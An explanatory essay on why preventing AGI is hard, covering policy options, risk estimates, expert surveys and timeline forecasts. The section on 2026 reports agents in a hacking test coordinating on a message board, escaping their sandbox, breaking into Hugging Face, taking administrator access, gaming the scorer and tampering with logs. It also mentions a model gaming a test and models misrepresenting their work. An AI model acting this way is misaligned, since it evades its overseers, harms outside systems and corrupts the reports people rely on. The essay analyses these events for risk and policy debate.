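# Four unknowns that make it hard to prevent AGI: its danger, its timing, its hardware needs and how fast it would become superintelligence

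## What would preventing AGI mean, and what would one need to know first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build one or both. Preventing AGI would mean a binding, enforced halt on building AGI or superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want such a halt, while others think it would be unnecessary, harmful or impossible to enforce.

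Their disagreement is partly about values, but much of it comes from four unknowns: how dangerous AGI would be, how soon someone could build it, how much hardware it needs, and how quickly it would lead to superintelligence.

### The terms

Experts disagree on what counts as AGI. The definition above is close to the one that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopted for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), sets a much higher bar for "full" AGI, which must do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No single person can do that. According to leaked documents, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that would make OpenAI $100 billion.

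Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date 69 years later when asked about the full automation of labor than when asked about machines outperforming people at tasks.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical structures that contain billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Training* sets these weights. A computer runs data through the network, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. Developers cannot fully predict the resulting behavior, largely because nobody writes it by hand. *Inference* is running the trained network to get answers.

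Engineers measure both in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total computation in a job such as a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Aguirre puts the training of models such as GPT-4 at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to match this. Running a model, which is called inference, takes far less computation. The original GPT-4 needed only a few times 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to produce text at about the pace of human thought. Newer models do much more inference because they give better answers when they work on a problem for longer.

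*Takeoff* is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes months or less and a slow one takes many years, though usage varies here too. Sarma and colleagues note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days and "slow" for decades to centuries. The researcher Paul Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. That would still be extremely fast by historical standards, so two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may expect change at very different speeds.

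As of December 2026, no developer has shown a system that can take over most paid cognitive work, but the best public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An estimate cited by Sarma and colleagues found that a year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person just under five hours. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research.

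### Four choices

People who argue about "stopping AI" often have different policies in mind. There are at least four, and evidence that would justify one may not justify another.

A government could ban AGI permanently. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, two members of the US Congress, propose such a ban for superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. They compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A permanent ban makes sense if the danger is very high and no amount of further research is likely to reduce it.

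Governments could instead halt development until certain conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from late 2025, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, gives more detailed conditions under which a halt might end. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and would need to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. There would also have to be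 strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

A pause, by contrast, is temporary. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they doubt it would be enough. The usual reply is that AI could do much of the alignment research itself, so even a short pause might achieve a lot. They think relying on this is a gamble, because early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly and may themselves be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended. A pause also gains little time if few join it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

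A proposal's name does not always make clear which policy it is. The American bill also contains a "pause" on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the pause as covering systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. It would last until a new federal department has its staff and its rules. Since it has no fixed end date, it is really a halt with conditions, which concern the regulator's readiness rather than the science.

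The remaining choice is to accept AGI and add safeguards, which is roughly what the leading developers do now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that calls for stricter protections when a model shows a specific dangerous ability, for instance in cyberattack or biology. Governments could add licensing, or give defenders early access to new systems. This approach appeals because society keeps the benefits of more capable AI and avoids the intrusive measures needed to enforce a ban. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, and that their own plan would forgo useful AI and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They still reject acceptance, because they expect AI to make at least one kind of weapon that is cheap to use and infeasible to defend against.

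### Why aim at superintelligence but stop earlier?

Most proposals for a halt aim to stop superintelligence, mainly because its harms may be impossible to undo. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the terrible damage people could do with AI as a tool, including engineered pandemics and police states, but they do not think it would survive a misaligned superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence is also easier to support than a ban on AGI because it seems to allow useful products. The Future of Life Institute introduces its statement by saying that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity.

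A halt timed for the last step before superintelligence would probably come too late. An AGI that can do AI research could find better algorithms, use them to build a better AI researcher, and repeat the cycle. Scher and colleagues think this loop could yield substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, so they want development to stop before anyone trains an AGI that can automate AI research.

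They also have practical reasons. As long as no such model exists, inspectors can concentrate on training, which takes large, conspicuous groups of chips. Once one exists, they must also police inference, because anyone who runs the model can put it to work. The model could also discover algorithms that cancel out government limits on hardware. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a limit meant to stop short of AGI needs a wide margin. Their proposed treaty would therefore cap new training runs below the scale of the leading models of 2025.

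Aguirre sees stopping AGI as a goal in itself. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, because that combination would let companies replace people wholesale. Concentrated power, mass disruption and war between states would remain threats even if engineers solved alignment completely. Aguirre would allow powerful AI that lacks the full combination, and would let humanity choose to build AGI later, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

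Lawmakers have found it hard to write a definition that covers only superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which describes AGI. The bill they introduced, as Stan reports it, refers to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, which is still far below superintelligence in the usual sense. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill reaches even further because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits it would ban. Somebody who supports a ban on superintelligence may therefore end up supporting a ban on AGI without having decided to.

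### The list of unknowns

A writer who posts as nerd_gatherer on LessWrong, an online forum where people have debated AI risk for many years, put together a useful list of what is missing. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* poses six questions:

1. How dangerous is AGI?
2. How close is anyone to creating the software for it?
3. How much hardware does it need?
4. How dangerous is superintelligence?
5. How close is superintelligence?
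6. Does AGI "go foom", that is, turn into superintelligence very quickly?

These questions reduce to four: danger, timing, hardware and takeoff speed. The two questions about danger belong together, although AGI and superintelligence may get different answers. If AGI comes first, the date of superintelligence is the date of AGI plus the length of the takeoff, so it is not a separate unknown.

| Unknown | What it decides | How the answer changes the policy |
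|---|---|---|
| Danger | Whether to prevent AGI | If it is low, safeguards may do. If it is high, even a very costly halt may be worth it. |
| Timing | By when a halt must be in force | With decades to spare, states can build up a treaty in stages. With a year or two, they must use the powers they have. |
| Hardware | What governments must control | If AGI needs a data center, they can track chips. If a home computer is enough, they must restrict research too. |
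| Takeoff speed | Whether people can correct errors | In a slow takeoff they can notice a mistake and stop. In a fast one they must get it right beforehand. |

The answers also interact. The more dangerous AGI is, the stronger the argument for a ban, but if AGI could run on a home computer, a ban might stop only cautious developers while others went on to build it. At any given level of danger, accepting AGI is safer if takeoff is slow, because there is time to change course.

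According to the LessWrong post, stopping AGI looks close to impossible, and stopping superintelligence in the near term would be the hardest thing humans have ever accomplished. The argument is mainly about hardware. Almost any computer from the past decade with 4 GiB of memory can run a small language model that holds a decent conversation, and some estimates suggest that AGI would fit on a home computer. If those estimates are right, the hardware is already everywhere, and governments would have to suppress knowledge of AI methods instead, which is harder than restricting machines.

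Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they look at how companies make AI today. Frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count. Both sides could be right, since running a model takes far less hardware than creating one. Even the LessWrong author grants that training a small language model on a good home computer would probably take a decade or so. So the case for "close to impossible" depends on somebody finding a way to build AGI with much less computing power, which may or may not happen soon. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would not hold up against such a method, and this is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

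### What research could settle, and what it could not

Better measurement would reduce some of this uncertainty. For example, how much AI contributes to AI research bears directly on takeoff speed and can be measured now. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best data, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies. If the companies shared these data with regulators or independent evaluators, outsiders would learn a good deal without anyone building a more dangerous system. The data would not settle how fast takeoff would be, since more automation might be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

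Other uncertainty may go away only when someone builds AGI. Researchers can test how today's models behave, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, good results on weaker models are limited evidence that more capable ones will be safe. Similarly, a team could prove that a particular machine is enough for AGI by building AGI on it, but a failed attempt would be weak evidence that the machine is inadequate, because someone else may later find a better algorithm.

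For a middle category of unknowns, the evidence comes from getting closer to AGI. One central dispute about timing is whether companies can reach AGI simply by scaling up existing methods. Sarma and colleagues would test this by checking whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle tasks that are truly new to them. A halt would forbid those runs, so some doubts about whether the halt was necessary would remain. Continued development would resolve those doubts, but it would mean taking on part of the risk.

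This matters most for a conditional halt. The halt could end if theory and work on weaker systems are enough for "broad scientific consensus" on safety, but if consensus requires experience with superintelligence, the condition can never be met and the halt is permanent in practice. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments and companies may have to make their most consequential decisions before the evidence is available.

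## How dangerous would AGI and superintelligence be?

Nobody has built AGI, so the case for expecting a catastrophe is mostly a chain of reasoning. It has four steps:

1. Companies will build AI agents that pursue goals over long periods and do it better than people can.
2. Training will not reliably give these agents the goals that their developers intend.
3. Money, computers and access help with almost any goal, and so does making sure that nobody can switch the agent off. The agents will therefore have reasons to gain power.
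4. People will fail to correct the problem, either because they notice it too late or because the AI stops them.

The best-known argument that superintelligence would be catastrophic is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like today's techniques would kill everyone on Earth. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think humans would lose control of it by default.

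Much of their argument is about goals. The book describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted" because they get their behavior from training. A review in Lawfare, a national security publication, identifies this as a core source of the danger. Training rewards good behavior, but many different goals can produce the same good behavior as long as situations stay familiar. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, add that researchers can sometimes find and activate the part of a network that corresponds to a concept, but nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give the network a chosen goal.

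Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence with the wrong goal might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment with enough attempts, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence may leave nobody to try again.

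### Where the critics disagree

Few critics reject all four steps. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the claim about goals. It argues that language models only predict, and that engineers add the parts that set goals and make plans, using conventional software that they understand. This describes early AI agents better than current ones. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at whole tasks, and OpenAI has traced some of its agents' misbehavior to that training.

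The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most complete opposing view. They accept that AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but do not think greater capability has to give them power. Organizations decide how much power an AI system gets and usually increase it gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with important decisions.

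Narayanan and Kapoor would also use methods that engineers already apply to other risky systems. Operators can give an AI only the access it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They consider deception by AI an important but solvable engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If those predictions turn out to be wrong, the case for lasting human control gets weaker.

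The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claim that people can control advanced AI without aligning it. Competition is one reason to side with the group. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company that makes a person approve everything its AI does will often lose to a less careful rival. They still expect badly controlled AI to fail in the market because it makes too many errors, and they want regulation where markets fall short. But they leave out military AI, where the pressure to hand over control may be greatest.

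Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers theory, parables and analogies but too little evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. Their objection is still reasonable. It does not show that any of the four steps is false, but it does count against near-certainty.

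Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take a position in between. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They think people could lose control of superhuman AI, with human extinction as the extreme case, but they treat this as a serious possibility rather than the expected result. AI might become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society time to respond. It could also speed up safety research. They want governments to get much better information about automated AI research, develop ways to constrain it, and prepare for its effects.

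### AGI and superintelligence pose different dangers

AGI could do great harm even if it does exactly what its users want, for example if they misuse it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. Defenders have better prospects in cybersecurity, where a fix can spread as fast as an attack.

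Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can control these, which also helps against attackers who have no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put less trust in training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

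Concentrated power is another danger, and obedient AI makes it worse. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only as long as nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A government that automates key functions of the state would also need fewer people to cooperate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. The median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of them will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

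This danger can also be a reason to oppose restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting powerful AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power further. A halt that binds every developer would not favor a few of them in this way, but whoever enforced it would need a great deal of power.

AGI could also automate AI research. People would then have fewer chances to notice faults in new systems, and Chan and colleagues think people might also lose the expertise to notice them. A misaligned AI could sabotage the training of its successors. So an AGI that is not very dangerous itself could lead to a very dangerous superintelligence, especially if takeoff is fast.

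People could recover from most of these harms, but perhaps not from a misaligned superintelligence. So someone can consistently believe that society can manage AGI and still want to ban superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite priorities. If they are right about AI, inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy deserve far more attention than a machine takeover.

### What the surveys found

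The most widely cited numbers are now three years old. They come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. Scher and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. The share was as high as 51% when the question was worded differently.

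Of these researchers, 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a common complaint about such surveys, that speculation about the future draws attention away from the discrimination, privacy violations and labor problems that AI causes today.

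Some prominent people gave higher estimates. Scher and colleagues quote Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic result at 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going badly wrong for civilization at 10–25%.

The newest detailed figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. It covered AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. In the rapid case, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic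 risk this century to AI.

The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public.

Another recent study looks far more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 participants in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the participants put the chance that AI will do mass harm or acquire dangerous abilities with weapons in the next five years at about 20%.

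| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | Median 10% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
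| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Catastrophe from AI weapons or mass harm within five years | About 20% |

The Delphi result is less of an outlier than it seems. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a similar answer about its smaller disaster. They gave it a 62% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which makes the overall chance by 2031 roughly 16%.

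### Why the estimates range from under 1% to over 90%

People who estimate the danger often answer different questions. Some estimate the chance of extinction, while others estimate the chance that ten percent of humanity dies, or that humanity is permanently disempowered, which might not kill anyone. Some estimates also assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction, but only if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

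Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Even before the event, their median estimate was around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in that survey. People who attend a talk about extinction are probably more worried than average, but the gap may also reflect the slightly different question and advances in AI since 2023.

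The wording of a question can change what its answer means. In an early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would later judge AI progress to have been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which many readers mistook for the probability of rapid progress. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its write-up after critics objected.

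People's estimates would still differ widely if everyone answered the same question, and the four-step argument helps explain why. Someone who gives each step a 98% chance of being true, if the steps before it are, should give all four together a probability of about 92%. At 50% per step the result is about 6%, and at 25% it is about 0.4%. Two people who disagree moderately about each step can therefore end up at opposite ends of the range.

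Experts are also unsure of their own views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Nobody has a track record of predicting how dangerous AGI would be, so forecasters can't be judged by who has been right before. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk offers neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so estimates of it are only personal judgments. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that AGI forecasting lacks resolved predictions to calibrate against, and that people in the same organization often reach very different conclusions about risk from the same data.

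Superforecasters have a track record, but only on short-term questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI specialist put it at 12%. The superforecasters may be better at judging probabilities in general, while the specialists know more about AI. We have no good way to tell which advantage matters more here, and nobody could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct.

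### What AI systems did in 2026

There is more evidence about how existing systems behave, and the most serious case is OpenAI's. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents instead turned an internal tool for installing software into a message board and exploited flaws in the tool to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for solutions to the test. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the first security problems in July did not understand its significance.

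Three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarizes their findings. Around 1,200 agents used a message board within a week. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat, and also tried to tamper with logs.

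The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded increasingly elaborate forms of cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had found it, so the hacking gained them nothing.

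One agent paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. At least one agent declined to take part, according to a discussion of the investigation on LessWrong. A commenter there also criticized OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access so tightly.

People disagree about what the incident shows. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices. She thinks talk of rogue AI excuses OpenAI and makes its products look powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the incident a "normal accident", a term for the failures that complex systems eventually produce. Ajeya Cotra, another of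 the investigators, calls it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Khlaaf and Cotra could both be right, because poor containment explains how the agents escaped but not why they tried to.

According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the break-in prompted questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two AI labs besides OpenAI, and the Sanders bill to ban superintelligence.

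Most cheating by AI is much simpler. OpenAI reports that when its models cheat, they usually take shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code, but that the cheating has become more complex as the models have improved. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software package. It exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission, and received a high reward. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed.

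Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. If this continues, people may not be able to rely on AI to do alignment research.

### What this implies for far more capable systems

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a small example of what the argument for catastrophe describes. For days, agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. They collected passwords and administrator rights because these were useful, and they tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI also found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorized communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks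 that are hard to contain.

There are good reasons not to extrapolate too far. These agents were trying to pass a test, not to rule anyone. They interfered with one another, and the company had deliberately given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. Even 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, accepts that such incidents have not yet done significant damage. OpenAI eventually noticed, stopped the agents, delayed some training and tightened its security. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to make technology safer through this kind of correction.

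People can only correct a problem they notice, though, and OpenAI's staff saw the message board weeks before they understood its significance. Tests may also miss problems. OpenAI's agents reasoned about how the test would score them, and a model that can do this might behave well only because it recognizes a test, so a good result is weaker evidence when the model is more capable.

The events of 2026 strengthen the case that training can produce agents with unintended goals, and that such agents will seek access and influence when it helps them. They are much weaker evidence that people will be unable to correct far more capable systems, because in OpenAI's case people did regain control. They also show a gap in relying on gradual deployment for safety, because OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company during a test, before anyone had deployed the main model.

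### Who has to prove the case?

The evidence is too incomplete to prove either that AGI would be safe or that it would be catastrophic. The side that has to prove its case will therefore usually lose, and much of the argument about a ban is about which side that should be.

Scher and colleagues put the burden on developers. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that society strictly regulates nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is weakened by a difference in evidence, since a nuclear regulator can draw on engineering models and records of past failures, while the 10% figure is a summary of opinions.

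Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those who want restrictions must justify them, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill were scholars and advocates of progress who did not share its premises and thought the government was overstepping its authority.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project rejects this category. The analogy is also imperfect, because the most informative experiments on AI may require building more dangerous systems, whereas observing an asteroid does not bring it closer.

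Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that a policy needs an especially strong justification if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. A ban on AGI clearly meets the first condition, but the other two are weaker objections to it. A developer is only indirectly responsible if criminals misuse its AI, but it is more directly responsible if an AI it built escapes control. A legislature could also pass a ban or ratify a treaty through normal democratic processes.

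Governments sometimes act without conclusive proof. On June 12, 2026, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which had just closed, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. But it takes much less evidence to justify restricting one product than banning a whole line of research.

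The Future of Life Institute's statement puts the burden of proof on developers, since its ban would last as long as experts disagree about safety. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, the same disagreement would prevent the ban from starting. They also think experts are unlikely to reach a consensus about AI risk. If so, whether there is a ban will depend heavily on which rule governments adopt.

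## How soon could AGI be built?

Forecasts made in 2026 alone range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" in 2047 and "all human occupations becoming fully automatable" in 2116 (wording as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, 2025). The 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with the fact that occupations consist of tasks, since machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by noting that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. But "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them. More likely, most respondents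 had not thought hard about either question, and "occupations" reminded them of obstacles that "tasks" did not.

Forecasts can also seem to conflict because computer scientists usually predict when a capable system will first exist, while economists predict when it will change the economy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Anyone planning a ban needs to know when the system will first exist, probably inside the company that built it. They need an even earlier date if, as Scher and colleagues argue, a halt has to begin before AI can automate AI research. Many of the most detailed forecasts are about that narrower milestone.

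### Surveys and prediction markets

The review by Sarma and colleagues compares the main forecasting methods. Language models largely drafted it, and the researchers directed and checked the work. The simplest method is to survey experts, who know the technology, and repeating the same questions shows how their opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

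The median forecast moved by 13 years in a single year, so the earlier answers probably had little basis. Rewording a question can also shift the date by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone stays the same. An older analysis of 95 predictions found that experts did no better than anyone else, and that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction. The sample was small, but the pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of these forecasts.

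Experts also disagree about much narrower questions. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets pool the guesses of many people and reward accuracy with points or money. They react to news faster than surveys do and have a good record on short-term, well-defined questions. In 2020, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median was about 2033. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found that the median was February 2033 in early September.

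These platforms have to turn AGI into a concrete test so that somebody can check who won. A concrete test is usually easier to pass than the broad idea behind it, which probably makes the forecast dates too early. Long-range markets are also small, because few people want to lock up money for decades. Sarma and colleagues warn that a rich participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price.

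### Extrapolating from trends

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that they have doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, which is tenfold growth a year instead of roughly threefold.

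To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a time horizon that would count as success and works out how many doublings remain:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

For example, going from the horizon of about five hours at the end of 2025 to a target of one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes 8.6 doublings. Models would get there around the end of 2030 if each doubling takes seven months, and around the middle of 2028 if each takes three and a half. A target ten times as long would add only about two years at the slower pace and one year at the faster pace. So the forecast depends much more on the pace than on the target.

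The recent pace may not last. It came largely from reinforcement learning, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which companies scaled up quickly because it had used only a small share of their computing power. They can't keep multiplying it once it uses a large share, so *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It also said progress would probably slow after 2030 if companies had not reached AGI by then, because continuing the current build-up of chips would cost trillions of dollars. Compared with a smooth curve, this makes AGI somewhat more likely to arrive either in the next few years or much later.

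The measurement has problems too. METR's tasks mostly involve coding, which is what AI companies work on hardest. Forecasters also have to decide how reliable an AI needs to be. A commenter on the post noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 had a very long time horizon at 50% success but was roughly on the existing trend line at 80%. And each new generation of models has to be tested on longer tasks, which cost more to create and to try out on people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures Model, worried in December 2025 that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, when the measurements would matter most.

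Another approach is to estimate how much compute AGI would need, often by comparison with the human brain, and then predict when developers will have that much. The AI Futures Project traces this method back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human level by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used the same method to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

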